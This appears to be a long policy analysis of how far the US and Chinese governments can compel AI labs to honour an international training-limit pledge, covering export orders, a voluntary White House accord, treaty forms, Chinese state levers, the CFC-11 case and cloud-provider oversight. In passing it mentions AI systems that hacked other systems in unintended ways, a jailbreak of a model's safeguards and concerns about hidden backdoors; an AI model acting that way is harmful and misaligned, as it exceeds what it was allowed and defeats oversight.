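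Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The order apparently came after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on June 26, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30 after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

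The legal basis for such orders is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even within the United States. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the Act exempts most decisions from the usual grounds for suing an agency. This helps explain why Anthropic fought the Pentagon in two courts but obeyed Commerce the same day and negotiated.

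Export controls are less useful for enforcing a limit on training. They apply to foreign access, so an American lab could keep building the model with American staff. Losing foreign researchers would slow most labs down, but it would not stop a training run. The lab could also keep selling the model to Americans if it could tell which of its users were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A lab that adopted them could obey the next such order and keep its domestic service running.

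### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

The government got OpenAI to limit a release without publishing an order. On June 26, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Officials approved a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic served as a threat to every other lab. That is plausible but hard to prove, because OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. According to Just Security, it was already planning to lobby for mandatory evaluations.

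Informal pressure is fast, and officials don't need to defend it in court. It works only on companies that value the government's goodwill or fear its other powers, and it may leave no record that another country could examine.

In early August the administration said it had finished the framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it. On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act to find out what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority supports it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, among other things, whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

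Secrecy may make sense for the tests, since a lab that knew the questions could train a model to pass, but it makes less sense for the rules on who must submit what. Other states cannot see this framework, whatever its quality, just as they cannot see the private contracts that the seabed tribunal rejected as a substitute for legislation.

### The White House accord of September 29

On September 29, days after Xi's visit, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026), summarising an Indian news report, lists its four commitments:

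- internal controls on AI systems
- an internal safety team
- independent audits or evaluations
- a committee of the board that checks whether the company fixes the problems found

The auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies also agreed to work to prevent their systems from hacking others in unintended ways, as had already happened at OpenAI and Anthropic.

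The accord does not set penalties or give anyone the power to enforce it. Trump called it morally binding and "almost like a constitution". He said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but named no members. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deceiving consumers, but that remedy would be slow and indirect. None of the four commitments requires a company to tell the government about an incident, information Washington would need for its new channel with Beijing.

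### Congress and the states

Congress could fill most of these gaps by passing a law that requires declarations and inspections and specifies when the government may stop a training run. However, courts may decide that the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights.

Several proposals cover part of what the government could require of AI firms. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. It recommends that Congress let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go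 to court. In June 2026, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described Congress as frozen on AI before the midterm elections. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

Some states have acted in the meantime. California requires large developers to disclose safety information. The administration wants to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, but a federal statute or a treaty can. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held that even executive agreements, mainly one with Germany, displaced a California law on Holocaust-era insurance claims.

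This conflict could help or harm a national pledge. Beijing would find one federal law with real duties easier to understand than 50 state laws. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, labs would lose some of the few binding duties they have, and Washington would know less about the labs.

### Can Washington stop a lab, or only stop one sometimes?

On one reading of these events, the government has shown that it can stop a firm within days. Anthropic switched off its best models on the evening it received the order, and OpenAI restricted a launch on request. Transformer concludes that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. A D.C. Circuit panel has also shown that some judges will defer to officials who cite national security. A rival that accepts this reading should worry more about Washington's willingness to control its firms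 than about its ability to do so.

The same Transformer article also makes the opposing argument, that a power the government uses case by case, without a statute written for AI, cannot support a lasting promise. It calls the June order "entirely arbitrary" because the order was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that the government had acted "arbitrarily and abruptly". The current president, who opposes strong regulation of AI, could decide differently, as could a future one.

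Each reading applies to a different kind of promise. The June order is good evidence that Washington could keep a promise to restrict a particular model after China gave it credible evidence of danger, at least if the model ran on the company's own servers and nobody had published the weights. The order is very weak evidence that Washington could keep a ten-year promise that no American lab would train a model with more than 10^27 operations. It interrupted access to finished models for less than three weeks and did not bar Anthropic from training another.

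Court challenges seem a smaller obstacle than the lack of a statute. Judge Lin objected to punishment for criticism and to a boycott that no law allowed. An order that applied the same limit to every lab, with published reasons, would avoid both objections, but Congress would still need to authorise it.

The June order may also make it harder for Washington to claim that it couldn't enforce a pledge. If an American lab breaks one and the administration does nothing, Beijing can ask why officials who removed Fable 5 in an evening could not act this time. Beijing would then be more likely to suspect what Putnam calls voluntary defection. That suspicion would sometimes be unfair, since officials can't stop a violation they don't know about.

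### Treaty, congressional-executive agreement or executive agreement

The United States can make a binding international agreement in several ways, which differ in how the agreement applies to companies and how easily a later president can undo it.

| Form | Who approves it | How it binds a lab | What a new president can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Usually through a separate statute | Probably withdraw alone, but not repeal the statute |
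| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both houses | Through the approving law, if it contains rules for companies | Perhaps withdraw alone (lawyers disagree), but not repeal the law |
| Executive agreement | The president | Only through powers the president already has | Abandon it and cancel the orders that carried it out |

A treaty may not bind companies when it takes effect. In *Medellín*, the Supreme Court distinguished treaties that courts can apply directly from those that need a statute, and lawyers generally agree that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself. That is why chemical inspections in the United States had to wait for Congress. A congressional-executive agreement can avoid this delay because the same law can approve the agreement and impose the duties. Congress has used this form for most large trade agreements and for the 1972 interim agreement with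 the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so the political advantage over a treaty, which needs 67, is smaller than it looks.

An executive agreement is the quickest form of international agreement to make and the least durable. President Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without asking Congress. Trump took the country out, Biden took it back in, and Trump left again in his second term. The autumn's informal understandings with China are even weaker.

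Presidents have withdrawn the United States from treaties without a Senate vote, as Jimmy Carter did with the Taiwan defence treaty and George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. When senators sued Carter, the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. But leaving a treaty does not repeal the statute that implements it. If Congress had made it a crime to exceed a training limit, it would normally remain a crime after withdrawal, although the Justice Department could stop prosecuting. Whether such a statute exists should therefore matter more to China than what form the agreement takes.

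The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 limits the president's choice. An agreement that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way must be made as a treaty or approved by Congress, and a ceiling that included military training runs might well qualify. The administration could avoid this by exempting the armed forces, but that would bring back the problem of relabelled training runs.

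### How much the government depends on the firms

Even with a good statute, the government would need people who understand the models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three bodies responsible for setting up the new tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The Treasury, another of the three, lacks the expertise to lead work on AI risks in general. Axios reported in June that Treasury Secretary Bessent and the National Cyber Director were in conflict over who should lead the response to advanced models, and that several advisers were leaving.

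The government can test models to some extent. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release, though not every frontier lab signed such an agreement. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude before it goes into use, and according to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. Yet the Pentagon argued in the same case that a model is a "black box" that could hide biases or back doors. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in this way than competitors' models. If the government's own tests cannot rule out such flaws, it has to trust whichever lab it buys from.

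The government also wants to use the labs' models. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation in court, the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos. Officials who need a company's models to find holes in their own networks have a reason to avoid a long dispute with it. That incentive didn't prevent the June order, but it may have helped shorten it.

The government's control is weakest in its information about what firms are doing. Unlike chemical plants, frontier labs have no duty under federal statute to declare what they are making. The June order began when Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and is one of Anthropic's largest investors, took its concerns to Bessent, not with a discovery by government testers. Companies will sometimes report one another, but they are likely to do so when it suits them, and they can see each other's finished products more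 easily than training runs.

Much of this weakness, like Norway's staff of six licensing officials, results from budgets and choices. Congress could fund more testers and require declarations. Until it does, the US government can tell China little more than what the labs and their business partners choose to disclose.

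## What the Chinese government can make its AI firms do

China also had no general AI statute as of November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), although the state planning agency wanted to speed up work on one. The lack of a statute constrains Beijing less than Washington, because Chinese courts are unlikely to stop the leadership as the Supreme Court stopped Truman. Officials can give a company an order first and look for a legal basis later. But they work through several separate channels, which the government built mainly to control speech, data and money rather than which models a lab trains.

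The legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that who owns a Chinese company is a poor guide to how much the state controls it. Like state-owned companies, large private firms depend on the state for licences, subsidies and protection, while the state controls its own companies less than its shareholdings suggest. They found that in 95 of the 100 largest private firms, the founder or controller belonged or had belonged to a political body such as a people's congress. If they are right, private ownership of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba is weak evidence of whether Beijing can direct them.

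### Party committees and special shares

Under the Communist Party's constitution, any organisation with at least three party members must form a party unit, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for the unit to operate. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the committee has no such right, and its main tasks are to promote party policy and encourage the firm to obey the law. Lin and Milhaupt found in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021) that most listed state-owned firms had written the party's role into their charters, while few private ones had.

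ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had a party committee, but the committee did not prevent the offence that led regulators to order the firm to close a joke-sharing app in April 2018. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen party work and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. A party unit at a lab might hear of a forbidden training run before any ministry did, since its members work there. But they also depend on the lab for their salaries, and in a private firm the party secretary is often one of its executives.

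Special management shares, often called golden shares, give the state a tiny stake with unusual rights. Sayari (2026), a corporate data firm, explains that they were meant to let media companies grow with private and foreign money while the government kept some influence. In January 2023, a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. The same day, the subsidiary appointed a director with the same name as a CAC official, according to South China Morning Post's *China's government to take 'golden shares' in Alibaba, Tencent*. The Standard's *China takes stake in Tencent unit* reported that another state entity bought 1 percent of a Tencent subsidiary for 600,000 yuan, or roughly $80,000.

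In 2016 the media regulator advised state bodies taking such shares to demand a board seat and the right to review content. NZ Herald reported that it was unclear what rights the government would gain in many of the later deals. The Alibaba stake was meant to tighten control over a streaming site and a web browser. Alibaba develops its Qwen models elsewhere in the group, so a director of the media subsidiary has no obvious vote on a training run. The state would need a similar share in the lab itself to get such a vote.

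### State money

In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). City governments invest too. Zhipu, a Beijing lab also known as Z.ai, raised money that year from investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. In a joint report, the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that China's release of open-weight models is a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. The report is not neutral, since its foreword compares Chinese AI to Huawei, but the city investments in Zhipu are publicly known.

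As an investor, the state can ask for information and refuse to provide more money, which gives it little hold over a lab with other backers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the lab's early work through his hedge fund, and in October 2026 DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). State money can also weaken oversight, because a city that owns part of a lab loses money if a regulator stops the lab's most promising project.

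### Registration and the security laws

Model registration comes closest to a licence. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion, which officials interpret broadly. Under the official technical standard, the company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. By the end of March 2025, the CAC and its local offices had registered 346 services.

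The tests mostly cover what a model writes, especially about politics, and aren't designed to measure whether it could help someone attack a power grid. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. A lab could therefore train a model with more than 10^27 operations, keep it for its own researchers and never have to register it. Trump's voluntary framework has the same gap, because it too starts when a company plans to release a model.

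China is ahead of the United States on incident reporting. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, most companies that operate networks must report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one hour. A hack like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify if it happened to a Chinese company. It is less clear whether a lab would have to report dangerous behaviour seen only in its own tests. Beijing could therefore choose to use the new channel to share some kinds of incident that Washington has no comparable right to be told about.

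China's security laws are broader. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, which gives officials a basis for demanding almost anything a lab knows. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese lab would have good reason to ask permission before showing its training records to foreign inspectors. Beijing can thus control what both it and a rival learn from a lab, and an agreement with inspections would need an explicit exception to the data law.

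### Passports, foreign sales and the Manus deal

In 2025 and 2026 the government extended its control over the people who build AI. DeepSeek employees began handing in their passports in March 2025. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reports that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the rule. By May 2026 government agencies had begun requiring leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes some of these restrictions as formally company policy but in practice government guidance.

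The Manus case shows that this control reaches beyond China's border. Manus's founders started the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion, but in April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the authorities also stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China. It quotes Damien Ma of Carnegie China, who warned that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. Founders who expect a travel ban may leave earlier and take their staff with them.

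In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they wanted to ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent "the risk of losing control over technologies and their improper proliferation", according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The draft was open for comment until November 15, but a rule requiring companies to register before exporting took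 effect at once, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) noted.

Stan, citing a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, gives the thresholds for large models as more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a rank among the world's ten most capable models. The draft would ban the export of models trained on what the state calls "core data", and of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work.

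The first threshold, 10^26 operations, is the same one Biden chose for his 2023 reporting rule. If the ministries adopt it, they will have a reason to ask labs how much compute they used, which an agreement on training runs would need to know. But the draft regulates exports, so a lab could exceed the threshold without breaking the rules. It also has large exemptions. Companies can still offer restricted models to foreigners through apps and paid online access, and technology that is already open source stays free to export. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week of the announcement, so the ministries either already knew their models well or reviewed them only briefly.

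### Sudden campaigns

Beijing's strongest tool is a campaign against a whole sector. The best-known one began in November 2020, when regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company founded by Alibaba's Jack Ma, days before trading was to start. Ma had just criticised financial regulators in a speech. The following April, regulators fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position, and the company said it accepted the penalty. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of the industry.

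The campaign also showed that informal pressure can fail. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company DiDi listed in New York even though the CAC had suggested that it wait. Within days the regulator opened an investigation and barred DiDi from taking new customers, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. DiDi had presumably concluded that the suggestion was not an order. The government could punish that mistake severely, but it had not prevented the listing.

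Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, explains this pattern in *High Wire* (2024). China's top leaders delegate regulation to agencies that know more than the leaders do. The agencies want to avoid hurting growth, so they enforce the rules laxly for years. When a crisis or a signal from the leaders makes a problem politically urgent, the agencies compete to look tough, and they go too far. Investors panic, growth suffers, and the leaders tell the agencies to relax. By early 2023 the leaders were easing the campaign against technology companies, and Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* described special shares as a gentler replacement for the campaign.

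If Zhang is right, Beijing is better at stopping something once than at supervising it for ten years. She thinks China regulates AI leniently because the government wants the industry to grow, which is consistent with this. Washington's record in 2026 was similar, in that it withdrew two models overnight but set no lasting limit on training. The United States mainly lacks a statute, which Congress could pass. A statute would help less in China, because its enforcement would still depend on what the leadership considered urgent that year.

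### Rival ministries and protective cities

Several agencies share responsibility for AI. The CAC oversees content and data, the industry ministry wants strong companies, the commerce ministry handles exports and the state planning agency guides investment. These aims can conflict. In the summer of 2026 the commerce ministry was considering limits on foreign access to models whose spread abroad was state policy, according to the House committee. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) calls the Chinese approach "managed pluralism", and the export draft reads like a compromise, since it sets strict thresholds but leaves most of the labs' foreign business alone.

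Chips are another source of friction. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. The government wanted both independence from American suppliers and a leading lab, but the engineers could not deliver both at the same time.

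Local governments have their own interests, because a successful lab brings a city jobs, tax revenue and prestige, and the city sometimes owns shares in it. In July 2025 Xi complained about competition between provinces, asking whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The Decoder reported that officials in Zhejiang, where DeepSeek is based, have screened investors before letting them meet the company's managers. Officials who protect a lab from outside investors might also protect it from an inspector sent by Beijing. Companies also apply for model registration through the CAC's provincial offices, so the first official to read a lab's file works in the province that benefits from its success.

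### What the firms know and the regulators do not

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of secretly relaying their customers' requests through Claude to collect its answers. It counted about 190 million exchanges between December 2025 and August 2026, including more than 151 million by Alibaba and about 23 million by Moonshot. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

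Citing reporting by The Information, Stan (2026) writes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the CAC summoned all seven companies and began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. The CAC needed no court order and could have told the companies to withdraw products. It was worried that Chinese users' data might have reached an American company. The investigation did not focus on Alibaba's operation, which was by far the largest.

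Seven of China's best-known AI companies had apparently been doing this for months before a report from a foreign competitor set off the investigation. The regulator may not have known earlier, or it may have known and tolerated it. Once the matter was public, it acted within two weeks on the part that threatened China, but not on the part that harmed an American firm. A rival that complains that a Chinese lab has broken an AI agreement should expect the same priorities.

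In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on a large share of the world's servers, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. China's industry ministry learned of the flaw from someone else about two weeks later, then suspended the cloud division from an information-sharing partnership for six months. Engineers everywhere tend to first tell the people who can fix a problem, and an incident channel between governments has to work against that habit.

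An offshore holding company does little to shield a firm from the Chinese government if the firm operates mainly in China. Alibaba and Tencent sell shares through holding companies in the Cayman Islands, but their staff and most of their servers are in China, where the government can reach them. The government has a harder time controlling a company that moves its staff abroad, as Manus began to, or trains its models in a foreign data centre.

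### The return of a banned gas

The CFC-11 case, mentioned earlier as an example of a government that lacked knowledge, is the best-measured test of a Chinese pledge that depended on private firms. Manufacturers once used the gas to blow bubbles into insulating foam. China joined the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, in 1991, and production for such uses should have ended by 2010. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, but without new production the leaks should shrink and the amount of CFC-11 in the air should fall at an increasing rate.

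Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell only about half as fast after 2012 as before. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 percent, which pointed to a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn peaks in CFC-11 began to coincide with peaks in other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Using a simple model, they estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year. Changes in the winds that carry the gas may account for up to half of that rise. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

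A year later, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They worked backwards from weather data and measurements at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to pick up pollution from eastern China before it disperses. The region accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody has identified where the rest came from.

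| Measurement | Tonnes of CFC-11 a year |
|---|---|
| Global emissions, 2002–2012 | 54,000 ± 3,000 |
| Global emissions, 2014–2016 | 67,000 ± 3,000 |
| Global rise | 13,000 ± 5,000, possibly overstated by up to half |
| Rise in eastern China, 2008–2012 to 2014–2017 | 7,000 ± 3,000 |
| Global fall, 2018 to 2019 | 18,000 ± 6,000 |
| Fall in eastern China, 2014–2017 to 2019 | 10,000 ± 3,000 |
| Unreported global production, 2013–2018 | 25,000 to 100,000 |

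Production exceeded emissions because most of the gas stays in the foam at first. By 2020, unreported production had added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the world's store of CFC-11, and this will leak out over the coming decades.

#### Beijing's response

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a London-based campaign group, sent undercover investigators to Chinese foam makers and published its findings in July 2018. Eighteen companies in ten provinces confirmed using CFC-11, according to the group's *Illegal ozone-killer CFCs a major threat requiring swift action*. Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions* reports that inspectors rarely visited the factories and that managers said it was easy to hide the evidence when one came. One manufacturer told the investigators that local officers phoned ahead to warn of checks by the city's environmental bureau.

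The environment ministry announced national inspections within weeks. It would send its own inspectors and ask local authorities to carry out "self-checks" (Reuters, 2018), although local authorities were part of the problem. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reports that two raids that August, one each in Liaoning and Henan provinces, found 30 tonnes of the gas. The Chinese embassy in London said that checks on 19 foam makers had found CFC-11 at one, cleared 12 and left six under investigation, according to Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. The ministry later checked 1,172 companies nationwide.

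Chinese officials denied that there was a regulatory vacuum, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China’s commitment to global treaty*. Between 2010 and the first half of 2018, the authorities found 24 cases of illegal production of ozone-depleting substances and 44 of illegal use. Fourteen of the cases involved CFC-11, and the authorities destroyed 84 tonnes of it, China Daily reported. They also punished four companies for using CFC-11, according to Cooling Post.

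Those 84 tonnes, seized over about eight years, equal roughly 1 percent of the extra CFC-11 that eastern China was emitting every year. The comparison is a little unfair to the inspectors, because seized stock is always smaller than what a factory has already made and sold, but they had still missed nearly all of the illegal trade.

CFC-11 emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimated that global emissions were back to their earlier level in 2019, before the pandemic could have affected them. Eastern China accounted for 60 percent of the fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Montzka and colleagues think the probable cause was stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere after 2017. It is somewhat unclear which measures worked. Emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China had dropped a year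 or two before those of CFC-11, so production may have started to decline before the scandal broke in May 2018. Beijing was already running a general campaign against industrial pollution, which may have closed some of the factories.

#### Unwilling, unable or unaware

Nothing in this record suggests that the central government wanted the gas. It gained no military or strategic advantage from cheap foam, it had outlawed production, and it acted soon after outsiders published the evidence. As in Japan and Norway, enforcement failed mainly because the government knew too little about what firms were doing. The factories were small and scattered, and some local officials also preferred to keep them open. Beijing could have learned more by measuring the air itself, so its ignorance was partly a choice, as Norway's was when it had only six licensing officials. China Daily reported plans for monitoring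 stations only after the scandal, with construction to start perhaps in 2021.

Foreign evidence was decisive because it did not depend on China's own reports, which put production close to zero throughout. Neither the Chinese government nor the factories could alter the air measured over Hawaii. The measurements in South Korea and Japan gave Beijing a region to search, and the undercover visits supplied the names of companies.

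Unlike foam makers, the Chinese companies that could carry out a training run of 10^27 operations are few and well known to the government, so Beijing could hardly claim to have overlooked them. But a training run releases nothing into the air that a foreign station could measure. A violation could also be harder to undo. In the CFC-11 case, closing factories stopped production and so prevented future emissions, but closing a lab does not remove a model that someone has already copied.

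### Close ties, easier compliance and easier cheating

The Chinese state's links to its firms support two opposite conclusions. The optimistic one is that they make a pledge easier to keep. The government can summon seven labs at once, hold their founders' passports and stop a listing without a judge's approval. If Xi promised that no Chinese lab would exceed a ceiling, a few meetings might be enough to make Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot comply, while the US government would still be seeking votes in the Senate.

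On a pessimistic reading, the same links let the state cheat through a company and deny it. An official can give an instruction orally, and a private lab can carry it out as ordinary business. State guidance can be hard to tell from company policy, and accounts differ on which of the two the passport rules are. The House committee's report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme behind a civilian front. Owning shares in a lab would not be enough to establish the state's legal responsibility, since a rival must normally prove that the government directed the forbidden run.

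Both conclusions can be true. The ties reduce a rival's doubts about whether Beijing can control its largest labs, but not about whether it would choose to. They also make it harder for Beijing to blame a violation on a disobedient firm. After the Manus order, few foreign governments would believe that DeepSeek had defied Beijing for a year without consequences. They would be more likely to believe it of a small company in a province that protected it, as with the foam makers.

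The American government could also disguise its direction of AI firms. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 after an informal request from American officials, and a request to build something could be just as informal. But more institutions can expose such an arrangement in the United States than in China, including courts and a hostile press. Anthropic's lawsuits put much official correspondence on the public record, and Chinese labs have not sued their government in this way.

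If an agreement on the largest training runs used the wording modelled on the Outer Space Treaty, a government would gain much less by passing off a run it had ordered as a company's own, because it would be responsible whoever gave the order. A government confident of its control over its labs would give up little by accepting that rule. If Beijing claimed such control but refused the rule, its rivals would have a reason to doubt either the control or its promise to comply.

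## Chipmakers and cloud providers as enforcers for the state

The US and Chinese governments both know too little about what their labs are training. Cloud providers know more, because they bill each customer by how many chips it uses and for how long. A government could therefore use suppliers as enforcers by requiring them to check, report or refuse customers.

Compute is easier to regulate through suppliers than the other things a lab needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that large data centres are detectable, chips can be counted and withheld, and very few companies make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier training, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. A government that supervised a dozen suppliers could learn something about every developer that rents or buys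 from them.

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman studied this kind of arrangement in *Gatekeepers* (1986), using examples such as lawyers and accountants. He argued that it works only if the gatekeeper can detect misconduct at a reasonable cost and the wrongdoer can't switch to a more lenient gatekeeper. The largest cloud providers probably meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because chips are resold and a lab can rent from a data centre in another country.

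### What a government could ask of suppliers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) sets out the best-known version of the proposal, in which cloud providers would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules. Governments have since adopted parts of this, mostly to keep chips from foreigners rather than to oversee their own labs.

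The most basic requirement is a know-your-customer duty to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, but it did not finish the rule before President Biden left office. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, providers were expected to ask some customers whether they meant to export the model they were training, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The government never enforced that rule.

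Washington has gone further with the chips it licenses for sale to China. Under conditions in the Federal Register (2026) from that January, the buyer must screen its remote users to keep out unauthorised ones. The conditions also require the applicant to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and an independent laboratory to test every shipment. A company in China thus has to check its customers on behalf of the American government. China's own Cybersecurity Law of 2017 similarly requires internet access providers and some online services to verify users' real identities.

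Providers would also have to keep records of how much compute each customer used. A forbidden run of 10^27 operations would take about 690 million chip-hours at the rate assumed earlier for an H100, and would cost the customer about $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. A single provider could hardly overlook a bill of that size, but if the lab split the run among 20 providers, each would see an ordinary large customer. Only a government that collected all the providers' records in a common format could add them up.

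To report large training runs, a provider has to distinguish them from other work. Heim and colleagues argue that it can usually do so without reading the customer's code or data. Chips used for training exchange data constantly and run near capacity for weeks, while chips that answer users' questions are busier by day than by night. The distinction has become less clear because labs now do much of their training by having a model generate answers and rewarding the good ones, which looks much like serving users. No federal statute requires American cloud providers to report such runs.

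Refusing service is the strongest measure. A cloud provider can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas a chipmaker can refuse a sale only before the chips ship. A mistaken refusal could ruin a start-up that had done nothing wrong, so a law that required refusals would need a quick appeals process.

### Confirming where chips are

A chipmaker that could check the location of its chips would keep some control over them after the sale. The usual proposal is to time a chip's reply to a server. The server sends a coded message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in China, whose nearest territory of any size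 is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

Estimating a chip's location from its reply time works better for confirming that the chip is where its owner says it is than for finding a missing one. A slow reply may mean distance or a bad connection, and a chip taken offline does not reply. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip remotely.

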